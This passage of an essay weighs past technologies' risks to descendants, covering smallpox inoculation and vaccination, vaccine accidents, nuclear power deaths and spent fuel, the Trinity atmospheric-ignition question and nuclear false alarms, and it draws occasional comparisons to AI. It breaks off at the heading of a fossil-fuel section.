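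The more serious problem is that inoculated people had real smallpox and could give it to others. If Boylston's 282 patients had died at the same rate as the rest of the town, about 23 would have died instead of six, so he saved roughly 17 lives. Natural smallpox killed about one patient in seven. If his patients caused 116 infections in people who would otherwise have escaped, those infections would have killed as many people as he saved. That is only 2% of the town's natural cases.

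Nobody knows how many infections the inoculations caused. William Douglass, the physician who led the opposition, compared 1721 with Boston's epidemic of about nineteen years before, which had spread slowly and killed fewer than 400 people. *On the Contagion of Inoculated Small-Pox*, a letter of 1811, revived his argument. The 1721 epidemic was deadlier, with 411 deaths in October alone, according to Research History. But the town had grown since the earlier epidemic, and children born after it had never been exposed to smallpox. Two epidemics are too few to separate the effect of inoculation from these other causes.

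Later evidence that inoculation spread smallpox is harder to dismiss. By early April 1752, perhaps 1,200 Bostonians had been inoculated, and about six people had died of natural smallpox. The recently inoculated then fell ill and "spread the infection likewise more speedily" among people who had declined inoculation, according to Benjamin Franklin, whom US Deadly Events quotes in *1752 — Early in year through at least Summer, Small-Pox Epidemic, Boston, MA*. More than 500 people died in that epidemic. Another letter of 1811, *On Infection from Inoculated Small Pox*, describes a shopkeeper's child whose inoculation in 1796 led to seventeen infections and eight deaths.

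Whether inoculation saved lives overall therefore depended on the place. When a whole village was inoculated at once, nobody was left to infect. Davenport, Boulton and Schwarz (2015), in *Urban inoculation and the decline of smallpox mortality in eighteenth‐century cities*, found signs that smallpox spread more easily in London and Manchester after about 1770, and concluded that inoculation did not reduce smallpox deaths in large towns. Their evidence does not show that inoculation caused the extra spread. Peter Razzell, the historian they were answering, thinks inoculation saved many older children and adults in London.

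Inoculation was thus a good risk for the patient but often a bad one for the neighbours. It is the only part of this history in which people imposed a serious danger on others without asking them.

### From cowpox to eradication

In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner took matter from a cowpox sore on a milkmaid's hand and put it into a young boy's arm. He later exposed the boy to smallpox, and the boy stayed well. HumanProgress' *Vaccines are saving lifes* rightly presents this as the start of a long run of good news, although no ethics committee today would allow the deliberate exposure to smallpox. Jenner's method removed most of the danger to the patient, because cowpox was far milder than smallpox, and it removed the danger to neighbours, because a vaccinated child did not give them smallpox.

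Others repeated the test on a small scale. The physician Benjamin Waterhouse began in Massachusetts in July 1800 with four of his own children and three servants. His 1802 essay, copied on the newsletter invisibleally, reports that all seven were then inoculated with live smallpox at a smallpox hospital and resisted it. In Paris in 1826, a hospital physician named Biot inoculated a group of boys, only some of whom had been vaccinated, with smallpox. According to *Report on the Protective Powers of Vaccination*, the vaccinated boys had slight inflammation for a few days, and the others caught smallpox.

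Inoculation continued alongside the vaccine for decades. By then its defenders claimed that it killed only one patient in 300, or even one in 500. Charles Murray doubted these figures in *Mr. Murray on Small-Pox and Vaccination* (1812) and blamed inoculation for the continued spread of smallpox in London, where the disease still killed nearly fifty people a month. Parliament banned inoculation in 1840.

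Mass vaccination had driven smallpox out of most rich countries by the mid-twentieth century. Elsewhere the disease still killed 1.5 to 2 million people a year in the mid-1960s, according to the Center for Global Development's *How do we know*. The World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its eradication programme in 1967. Its teams looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each case, so the virus ran out of people to infect. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO's member states declared the disease eradicated on 8 May 1980. Channels TV's *How We Eradicated Smallpox* (2020) reported that health workers gave half a billion vaccinations over ten years at a cost of $300 million, and that the WHO estimates the world has saved well over $1 billion every year since.

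Unlike printing or industrialization, smallpox eradication was a decision by an identifiable body of governments, acting on behalf of the world after more than 150 years of experience with the vaccine.

### Three failures

Early vaccinators kept cowpox going by passing it from one child's arm to the next. In 1861, at Rivalta in northern Italy, a doctor took cowpox matter from an infant with undetected syphilis. More than forty of the sixty or so children in that chain caught syphilis, and some of them infected their mothers. The sores appeared within weeks, and a surgeon from Turin traced them back to the source. Doctors in Naples had long grown cowpox on calves instead, which avoided this risk. Other countries adopted the method from the 1860s, but Britain outlawed arm-to-arm vaccination only in 1898, 37 years after the Rivalta outbreak.

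The polio vaccine accident of 1955 happened much faster. Jonas Salk's vaccine contained poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. After a trial in which more than 400,000 children received it, the American government licensed it within a day. One manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories in California, failed to kill all the virus. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) gives figures of about 120,000 contaminated doses, 164 people severely paralysed and ten dead. Some victims were relatives and neighbours of vaccinated children. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Pandemic Flu, the Cutter Incident and Vaccine Liability* gives 200 people paralysed and 40,000 mild cases.

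Paralysis from Cutter's polio vaccine came four to ten days after the injection and tended to start in the injected arm. Idaho usually had about eleven polio cases between April and June. In 1955 it had 88, and the Cutter vaccine accounted for 84 of them. Children who had received other companies' vaccine showed no such pattern. The government heard of six cases on 26 April, and Cutter recalled its vaccine the next day. Vaccination resumed within weeks under stricter quality control, according to DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation*. Officials had released most lots after reading the manufacturers' paperwork, but manufacturers now have to submit samples from every lot.

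Salk's trial had shown that the vaccine worked, but not that every factory could make it. The manufacturers did not fully understand the process for killing the virus, according to *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor 2006), a review of Paul Offit's book on the affair. The Swedish virologist Sven Gard had already presented evidence that Salk's process was unreliable, but Salk did not change it. Vaccine from a second company, Wyeth, caused 37 cases, and the report on them stayed secret.

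The third failure came in trials of a vaccine against RSV (respiratory syncytial virus), a common infection that is most dangerous to infants. Between 1965 and 1967, researchers in the United States gave children a vaccine made from killed RSV. When the virus later spread, many of the youngest became sicker than unvaccinated children. In one trial, 80% of vaccinated children needed hospital treatment, compared with 5% of the control group. Two vaccinated children died, although RSV can kill unvaccinated children too. In another trial, 69% of vaccinated children developed pneumonia, compared with 9% of controls, according to the review *Respiratory syncytial virus*.

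Without a control group, the researchers might have mistaken this for a bad RSV season. The vaccine never reached the public. *Vaccine-Associated Enhanced Respiratory Disease*, a 2026 review, faults the researchers for never exposing the vaccinated animals to RSV, a test that later reproduced the harm in several species. It also criticizes their choice of subjects, who included poor Black children and homeless children in a welfare institution. Developers now look for this kind of harm in animals before they vaccinate infants.

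Caution also had a downside. RSV kills up to about 200,000 young children a year, according to *Vaccine-enhanced disease*. More than half a century after the first vaccine failed, there is still no licensed RSV vaccine for children, though vaccinating pregnant women and giving infants antibodies both help. Nobody knows how much sooner a safe vaccine would have come if the first had not failed so badly.

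### The lives saved

Shattock, Johnson and colleagues estimate in *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* (The Lancet, 2024) that vaccination against 14 diseases prevented 154 million deaths between 1974 and 2024, 146 million of them among children under five. Measles vaccine accounts for 93.7 million of the deaths prevented. They attribute 40% of the worldwide fall in infant mortality to vaccination.

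They compared the real world with an imagined one in which nobody received these vaccines after 1974. For measles and polio, they simulated how infection spread in all 194 WHO member states. For eight other diseases, they extended existing models, most of which covered 110 countries from 2000, to other countries and earlier years. For diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough and tuberculosis, they worked back from recorded deaths, using vaccination rates and how well the vaccines work.

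The 154 million is therefore a calculation, made by comparison with an imagined world that has no vaccines but is otherwise much the same. The paper gives no reliable range of error around the total. The WHO paid for the work and employs several of its authors. But the total leaves out the benefit of ending smallpox, because the imagined world is already free of the disease. The University of Pittsburgh quotes a separate WHO estimate that ending smallpox avoided about 40 million deaths in twenty years.

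Two earlier studies do give ranges. Both come from the Vaccine Impact Modelling Consortium, whose models Shattock and colleagues extended for eight of their diseases, so an error in those models would affect these estimates as well as the 154 million. *Estimating the health impact of vaccination against ten pathogens* estimates that vaccination prevented 37 million deaths (range 30 to 48 million) in 98 poorer countries from 2000 to 2019. *Lives saved with vaccination for 10 pathogens across 112 countries* estimates 50 million (range 41 to 62 million) for vaccinations given in the same years. The second total is higher partly because it covers more countries and includes later deaths that those vaccinations will prevent. Even the low end of each range is tens of millions of lives.

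### What else descendants inherited

People born since 1980 have never had to fear smallpox, but they have inherited the virus. The United States and Russia each keep a stock in a secure laboratory, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *Smallpox*. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, smallpox from a laboratory at Birmingham University's medical school killed a photographer who worked nearby, according to EBSCO. Destroying both stocks would not entirely remove the danger, because the virus's genetic sequence is public and Canadian researchers have already rebuilt a related virus, horsepox, from purchased DNA.

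Descendants have also inherited a lack of immunity. Where smallpox was always present, most adults had survived it as children, so it mainly struck the young. Today hardly anyone under 45 has had the disease or the vaccine. In this respect the modern world is more like Boston in 1721, which smallpox reached only every couple of decades, than like London, where it was always present. The smallpox vaccine also gave some protection against mpox, a related disease that has spread more among people since routine vaccination stopped.

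A 1977 flu outbreak shows how stored germs and fading immunity can combine. A strain of H1N1 influenza that had vanished twenty years earlier reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. It was almost identical to strains from about 1950, and Dhawan and colleagues attribute its return to a laboratory accident. Most of the people it infected were under 21 and had never been exposed to it. Fortunately, the illness was mild.

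A return of smallpox would be severe, but governments hold vaccine against it. Rizzo, writing for the drug company Pfizer, says the United States has enough for every citizen. A release could still kill a great many people before the doses reached them. Even so, descendants are much better placed than their ancestors were, because they have the vaccine and people have already eradicated the disease once.

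### Why the risk stayed manageable

Boylston began with three people, Jenner with one boy and Waterhouse with seven members of his household, so none of them risked more than a few lives on an untried method. The Cutter accident happened when that restraint lapsed and about 400,000 people received one company's vaccine in ten days. A small trial limits the harm only if the later expansion is slow enough for people to notice new faults.

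Most of the harm also appeared within days or weeks, and more people were harmed when it took longer. In 1942 the American army's yellow fever vaccine contained human serum carrying a hepatitis virus, which can take months to cause symptoms. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, the vaccine infected 330,000 soldiers, caused 50,000 severe cases and killed 62. Between 1955 and 1963 millions of people received polio vaccine containing a monkey virus called SV40. Later studies have not shown that it gave them cancer, but no trial of a few months could have ruled that out.

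Vaccination could be stopped because withdrawing a vaccine left people facing the same disease as before. Inoculation with live smallpox lacked this safeguard, since an infection that had already passed from Boylston's patients to their neighbors could keep spreading after he stopped inoculating.

Finally, most of the people who took the risk stood to gain from it. Boylston's patients faced an epidemic and accepted a 2% chance of death to protect their own lives. The boys in Paris and the children in the welfare institution had much less to gain and little say. But the case for vaccination never depended on the claim that people not yet born would be grateful, so it is no precedent for exposing everyone to a large danger for their descendants' sake. It is a good precedent for trying something risky on a few willing people who may benefit, provided that the harms show up in those people, which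 may not be true of AI.

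## Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, discovered that uranium nuclei can split. Each split releases energy and neutrons that can split further nuclei, which makes a chain reaction possible. A reactor holds this reaction steady and uses its heat to boil water and generate electricity. In a bomb, the reaction runs away within a millionth of a second and can destroy a city. Bombs came first, in 1945, and power stations followed in the 1950s. People born since then have inherited both technologies, whose records differ so much that it makes little sense to average them.

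### Deaths per unit of electricity

Most deaths from electricity generation come from air pollution during normal operation, so a fair comparison has to count these as well as deaths from accidents. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson did this for European power plants in a 2007 paper in The Lancet. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* combines their figures for coal, oil and gas with later ones for other sources. The unit is deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh), roughly the electricity that 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

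| Source | Deaths per TWh |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

Our World in Data assumes 433 deaths from the 1986 accident at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and 2,314 from the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Dividing their sum by the 96,876 TWh that nuclear reactors generated between 1965 and 2021 gives 0.028 deaths per TWh. Markandya and Wilkinson's nuclear figure, about 0.07, was higher but still only around a three-hundredth of their figure for coal. The gaps between nuclear, wind and solar are smaller than the uncertainties, so safety is a strong reason to prefer nuclear power to coal but not to wind.

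The coal figure is probably too low. Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) still relies on the 2007 paper's rates for European plants, which have stricter pollution controls than most and tend to be farther from cities than Chinese plants. Researchers also now think air pollution is more harmful than they did in 2007. Applying the 2007 rates to the world's fossil-fuel electricity in 2021 gives 280,000 deaths, while newer research implies 1.1 to 2.55 million. On that basis, coal would kill 93 to 224 people per TWh. This correction is rough because researchers disagree about how many people air pollution kills.

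A historical average can mislead, as the hydropower figure does. Dams killed about 176,000 people between 1965 and 2021, 171,000 of them in the 1975 failure of China's Banqiao Dam. Without Banqiao, hydropower would look as safe as wind. Nuclear power's record may likewise be missing an accident much worse than Chernobyl. But an accident would have to kill about 270,000 people to make nuclear power as deadly as gas has been.

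### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The figure of 433 deaths for Chernobyl is close to the lowest that anyone defends. Our World in Data lists 30 people who died from the explosion or acute radiation sickness, 19 survivors of the sickness who died later, and 369 members of the public, many of them affected by contaminated milk and food. These add up to 418, but the difference from 433 is too small to matter.

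Other estimates of Chernobyl's death toll are far higher. The WHO and other UN bodies projected in 2005 that up to about 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die from the radiation. A team led by the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis projected about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065, and Greenpeace put the total above 90,000. A 2009 book by the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov and two colleagues claimed 985,000 deaths by 2004, but reviewers objected that it blamed the accident for deaths with other causes.

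Much of the disagreement concerns very small doses. High doses of radiation raise a person's risk of fatal cancer by roughly 5 percentage points per sievert, the unit of dose. Many forecasters assume the same rate holds at low doses. On that assumption, if 100 million people each received a thousandth of a sievert, their combined dose of 100,000 sieverts would cause 5,000 deaths. Nobody could detect those deaths among the twenty million or so people in the group who will die of cancer anyway. The UN's scientific committee on radiation declined to project a toll from low doses at Chernobyl because it considered the uncertainties unacceptable. That is defensible, but leaving low-dose deaths out of a total has the same effect as assuming there were none.

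The dispute over Fukushima is about the evacuation. Japan's government has attributed one death, a worker's lung cancer, to radiation. Nearly all the others among the 2,314 deaths were caused by the strain of evacuation and displacement, and many were of elderly people whom officials had moved out of hospitals and care homes. In hindsight, some of them would have been safer staying where they were, but the officials who ordered the evacuation in March 2011 did not know how much radiation the reactors would release.

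### One reactor's lifetime output

A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time for 40 years produces about 7.9 TWh a year, or 315 TWh over its life. Multiplying that total by the rates above gives the expected deaths from the same electricity under different assumptions.

| How the electricity is generated | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Coal, 2007 European rate | 7,800 |
| Coal, corrected for newer pollution research | 29,000 to 71,000 |
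| Nuclear, with 433 deaths at Chernobyl | 9 |
| Nuclear, with 16,000 deaths at Chernobyl | 60 |
| Nuclear, with 985,000 deaths at Chernobyl | 3,200 |

Even by Yablokov's estimate, coal is more than twice as deadly as nuclear power. Reactor accidents would have had to kill about 2.4 million people by 2021 for nuclear power to match the lower rate for coal. Gas would have caused about 900 deaths for the same electricity, so it is safer than nuclear power only by Yablokov's estimate.

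Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen used the same approach in 2013 to estimate that nuclear power had prevented 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. They took their fossil-fuel death rates from Markandya and Wilkinson, so their result is not independent evidence for those rates. They also assumed that coal would have supplied nearly all the electricity that reactors generated. If gas had supplied it instead, the same method would give fewer than 200,000 deaths prevented. The true number is probably in between, because countries without reactors burned different fuels, and some would have used less electricity.

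### Spent fuel

Most of these benefits went to people alive while the reactors ran, who breathed cleaner air. The waste will last much longer. Operators remove uranium fuel from the reactor when it can no longer sustain an efficient chain reaction. The used fuel is still hot and intensely radioactive, so they keep it under water for at least five years. They can then move it to dry casks, which need no pumps or fans.

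The most active products, such as caesium-137, lose half their radioactivity about every 30 years, so only a thousandth is left after three centuries. Plutonium-239 takes 24,000 years to lose half of its radioactivity. Antena 3's *Deșeuri nucleare îngropate la peste 400 m adâncime* reports that the spent fuel's radiation will fall to the level of natural uranium ore after 100,000 years, which is more than 3,500 generations of 28 years each. The reactor in the example would leave only about 800 tonnes of spent fuel, while a coal plant of the same output would leave millions of tonnes of ash.

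In 1995 the International Atomic Energy Agency set out the governing principle that people should manage radioactive waste without imposing "undue burdens" on future generations. It also said that the predicted health effects on those generations should be no greater than people accept today. A 1997 treaty adopted similar wording. "Undue" is vague, and the principle can support either burying spent fuel or keeping it in casks. Burial spares descendants the work of guarding the fuel, but makes it harder to recover if they find a use for it or a fault in the design. Casks leave them free to choose, provided that every generation keeps paying for guards and new casks. A society that collapsed for a century could not do that, which is the main argument for burial.

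Finland has gone furthest towards burying its fuel. On 22 October 2026 its government gave the company Posiva the world's first operating licence for a permanent repository, called Onkalo, according to OKDIARIO's *Nadie lo había hecho antes* (2026). Posiva will seal the fuel in copper canisters, lower them about 430 metres into bedrock and pack them in clay, which swells when wet and fills the gap between canister and rock. The licence allows up to 6,500 tonnes of fuel, or about 3,300 canisters, at no more than 60 canisters a year. At that rate, the example reactor's 800 tonnes would take about seven years to bury.

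Posiva cannot start disposing of spent nuclear fuel yet. *Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle* (2026), a statement by Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, found that the plans met the safety requirements but added that operations need a separate approval. As of 30 October, Posiva had announced no starting date, according to Blueconomy's *Scorie nucleari sotto terra per sempre* (2026). The regulator had postponed its statement several times. STUK's *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* explains that Posiva had replaced the clay in its original design and still had to show how the new clay would perform over tens of thousands of years.

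The utilities that own Posiva are paying to bury the spent fuel, so the people who used the electricity are covering most of the cost. But the burials will probably continue into the 2120s, fifty years after the current licence expires, and people not yet born will do much of the work.

The United States has much more spent fuel and no comparable plan. Joule Post's *95,000 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Sit in Pools and Casks* (2026) reports about 95,000 tonnes at nearly 75 sites and projects 180,000 tonnes by the time today's reactors retire. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study, but the law caps it at 70,000 tonnes, which is already too little. The government spent nearly $15 billion on the project, according to OKDIARIO's *America built a nuclear tomb under the Nevada desert*. Nevada opposed the site throughout. Government auditors later found that the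 Department of Energy cited no technical or safety problem when it moved to end the project. Yucca Mountain is still the legally designated site, but Homeland Security News Wire's *America's Nuclear Waste Impasse* reports that licensing is suspended and there is no opening date.

In July 2026 Tennessee, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Utah and Idaho signed non-binding agreements that could bring them waste sites along with reactors and fuel factories, according to AP's *5 states offer to accept nuclear waste in exchange for help* (2026). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said in Straight Arrow's *The US has a nuclear waste problem* that the government was only giving states approval to raise their own money, although AP mentions federal loans. West Virginia withdrew its bid after residents near Harpers Ferry learned, too late to be consulted, that the state had offered a quarry there.

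The American casks have caused no disaster, and the Department of Energy considers them safe for the foreseeable future. They mostly require money and attention from later generations. Taxpayers have paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages because the government did not start taking the fuel away in 1998, as it had promised. Many of those taxpayers were children, or not yet born, when the reactors started up.

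### What refusing nuclear power cost

Rejecting a technology also affects later generations. In his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, believing they were saving the world from meltdowns, weapons and poisoned water. In his view, they tied the industry up in bureaucracy and drove up its costs, which forced countries to burn more fossil fuel and helped to cause climate change. Their certainty was "as misplaced as it's possible to be", he writes, and "Our descendants will suffer the consequences." He adds that the extra warming might turn out to prevent an ice age. He concludes that nobody should be confident about a detailed story of where a technology will lead, whether hopeful or frightening.

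The best evidence for Aaronson comes from plants that were already built. A utility on Long Island, New York, spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham reactor, which never entered commercial service because local and state officials would not agree to an evacuation plan. Germany decided after Fukushima to close all its reactors and shut the last in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because German coal plants ran more. Construction costs cannot explain why these reactors closed, because that money had already been spent.

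Activists are harder to blame for the reactors that were never built. American utilities cancelled more than 100 orders, including every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978, so the collapse in orders began years before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year. After the oil shock of 1973 it grew less than half as fast, and utilities found they had ordered far more plants than they needed. High interest rates then raised the cost of projects that took ten years to build. Costs remained a problem long after the protests had faded. Two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, where politicians broadly supported them, started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original budget.

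Opponents still influenced some of those costs. Regulators changed safety rules while plants were under construction, partly in response to public pressure, and builders had to tear out finished work. Aaronson complains that critics treated any nuclear plant cheap enough to compete as unsafe. American regulators have long required radiation exposure to be "as low as reasonably achievable", which leaves no obvious point to stop spending. AP reports that in 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed replacing that rule with dose limits. Without the activists, perhaps a third of the lost reactors would have gone ahead, or perhaps a tenth, and nobody has found a way to settle it. Activists were one of several causes of the losses in the United States and probably the main one in Germany.

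Whether they were reckless as well as wrong depends on what they could have known. A commenter on Aaronson's post suggests that many expected oil and gas to run out soon anyway, in which case blocking reactors would not have locked in fossil fuels for long. That partly excuses them on climate, but not on coal smoke, which had killed thousands of Londoners in a few days in December 1952, long before the protests began. An activist in 1980 could have seen much of the problem by comparing reactors with coal plants instead of with an ideal, clean source of power.

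Opponents of nuclear power feared that civilian programmes would spread the means to make bombs, and this fear was better founded than Aaronson allows. Comparisons of deaths per TWh leave out that risk. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Aaronson writes in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that the world would be better if A. Q. Khan had never learned to build nuclear weapons. Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, obtained centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a company that enriches uranium for power stations. Nobody can put a number on this risk, but one nuclear war could kill more people than reactors have saved.

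Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, accepts much of Aaronson's reasoning and agrees that a world that never tried to build AI would be depressing. But he thinks a society should take many good bets without staking everything on any one of them. By that standard, building reactors and refusing them were both bets a society could survive losing. Some nuclear scientists, however, had already worried that they might be risking the whole planet.

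### Would the first bomb burn the air?

In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley, California, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The bomb would be far hotter than anything people had made before. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made the surrounding nuclei fuse as well, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. The bomb could not be tested on a small scale first, as a vaccine can, because if the danger was real, the first explosion would kill everyone.

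*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes what followed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, later the scientific director of the bomb project, took a train to see Arthur Compton, who ran its Chicago laboratory. They talked at Compton's lake house in Michigan and agreed that they needed more evidence. Nautilus dates the visit to July 1943, but summer 1942 fits better with the Berkeley meeting. Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The two men nevertheless kept the project going because they feared Germany would build a bomb first, and they had the risk calculated in the meantime.

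Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's work and concluded that a runaway reaction was extremely unlikely. The usually cited calculation, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943, but historians know it mainly from references, so it is not certain that the scientists relied on the same reasoning before the test.

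The 1946 report compares two rates. Hot air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse, with each fusion yielding up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). It loses energy because electrons in the hot gas give off X-rays, which escape through the transparent air around them. The comparison gives what the three physicists called a safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

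If the factor is above 1, the burning dies out. Wherever they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made ignition more likely. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse about as easily as their size would permit, although electric repulsion keeps most of them apart. Even so, the factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, with a minimum of about 1.6 at just over 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. A bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees.

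They also worked out how much air would have to reach that temperature. In too small a volume, the fast particles from each fusion would fly out before they could heat anything. They considered a sphere of air with a radius of 57 metres. Heating it to 10 MeV would take the energy released by completely fissioning more than 1,000 tonnes of uranium or plutonium. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, most of which did not fission. The margin was therefore much wider than 1.6 alone implies. The report still ended by recommending further work, because its argument was complicated and no one had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

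The scientists who watched the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 relied on theory, without the key measurement, to judge whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Enrico Fermi reportedly took joking bets on whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. The flash lasted so long that James Conant, a senior official on the project, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. That October, Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the first calculations had extrapolated further from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to make it look safer.

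Physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee made the measurements in the early 1950s, using an accelerator built for the purpose. They did not know why the government wanted the data. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity, and the air did not ignite. A 1979 study concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

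According to a popular story from a 1959 article by Buck, Compton decided to go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. Bethe called this nonsense and said that igniting the atmosphere "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He was right about the physics, but nobody at Trinity could be quite as sure that the calculation was free of mistakes, so they still had to allow for some chance of error. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll expected about six megatons and got fifteen, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The margin against igniting the air was far too wide for an error of that size to matter, but the scientists still had to check it.

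A handful of physicists made the decision. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear war planning for the American government, found no evidence that they had told civilian leaders about the question. According to his armaments minister, Albert Speer, Hitler did hear of it and was "plainly not delighted", but Germany neglected the bomb for other reasons. Fear of a German bomb had justified continuing in 1942, but that fear ended when Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test. By then the scientists were confident of their calculation, and the war against Japan gave the government another reason to continue.

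The scientists who faced the ignition question came closer than anyone else in this history to knowingly gambling with everyone's future. Their decision to proceed is a poor precedent for accepting a sizeable risk, because they believed the chance of ignition was practically nil. Compton's remark to Buck, if she reported it accurately, suggests that he would have stopped if the risk had been real.

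### Two false alarms

The larger danger was deliberate use of the weapons. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed at least 150,000 people. By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each do far more damage, and an error could have led either of them to start a war.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small explosive charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, the batteries were running down and the heat on board was extreme. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on the submarine, recalled that the captain concluded war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it, and the submarine surfaced. Other Soviet officers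 have given different accounts and doubt that the captain came so close to firing. They agree that the torpedo was there and that nobody outside the submarine could have stopped him from firing it.

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when satellites reported one American missile launch, then four more. Tension was high, as the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the alarm. Petrov could not launch missiles himself, so the danger depended on what his superiors would have done in the few minutes after he reported an attack. They might well have waited for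 radar confirmation too.

### Why the nuclear risk continues

The risk that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere lasted a few seconds, but the risk of nuclear war recurs every year, because the weapons still exist and a government that thinks it is under attack may have only minutes to decide how to respond. The world had about 12,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-2020s, some 2,000 of them ready to launch at short notice. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. If the risk of nuclear war were one in a thousand per year, it would add up to almost 10% over a century. Nobody knows the actual annual risk, and eighty years without a nuclear war are weaker evidence about it than they seem.

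Some historians credit nuclear weapons with keeping the great powers from fighting each other directly since 1945. If they are right, later generations have inherited a large benefit along with a small chance of a much larger loss. A team of climate and crop scientists led by Lili Xia estimated in 2022 that soot from a war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. Other researchers think less soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In most scenarios some people survive, but how far they could rebuild is uncertain. Nuclear war is one of the reasons Aaronson gives for why, even before AI, he put the chance of existential catastrophe this century well above 2%.

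Governments have reduced some of the danger. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, after the tests had nearly doubled the radioactive carbon in the air. Some of that carbon remains in people's bodies today. The Soviet Union also set off more than 100 nuclear explosions for engineering purposes, mostly underground, before 1989, so Aaronson is only partly right to cite the ban as part of a deliberate choice never to make such explosions a normal civilian tool.

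The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986, so a society can dismantle most of its weapons even though the knowledge of how to build them remains. South Africa made six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, and it is still the only country to have given up nuclear weapons it built itself.

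## Fossil fuels, leaded petrol and CFCs: costs passed forward

The smoke from a coal plant mostly harms people who live at the same time as the plant's customers, and often near them. The carbon dioxide (CO2) it also emits warms the whole planet, and the warming lasts long after the customers have died. Spent nuclear fuel also outlasts the people who used the electricity, but operators can keep it in casks or bury it, whereas CO2 mixes into the air within a year or so and nobody has an affordable way to remove much of it.

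CO2 is a *stock pollutant*, meaning that it accumulates and its harm depends on the total released over time. Friedlingstein et al. (2026) estimate in *Global Carbon Budget 2025* that about half of the CO2 people emitted in the past decade stayed in the air, while the ocean took up 29% and the land 21%. If people stopped emitting tomorrow, the warming so far would largely remain for centuries. Sea level responds even more slowly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, expects seas to rise by 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stops at 1.5°C, and by 2 to 6 metres at 2°C, though it has low confidence in these figures.

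A family that drove to the seaside in 1970 got the whole benefit that year, but most of the harm will fall on people who were not yet born and so could not vote, bargain or sue.

### Warming by date of emission

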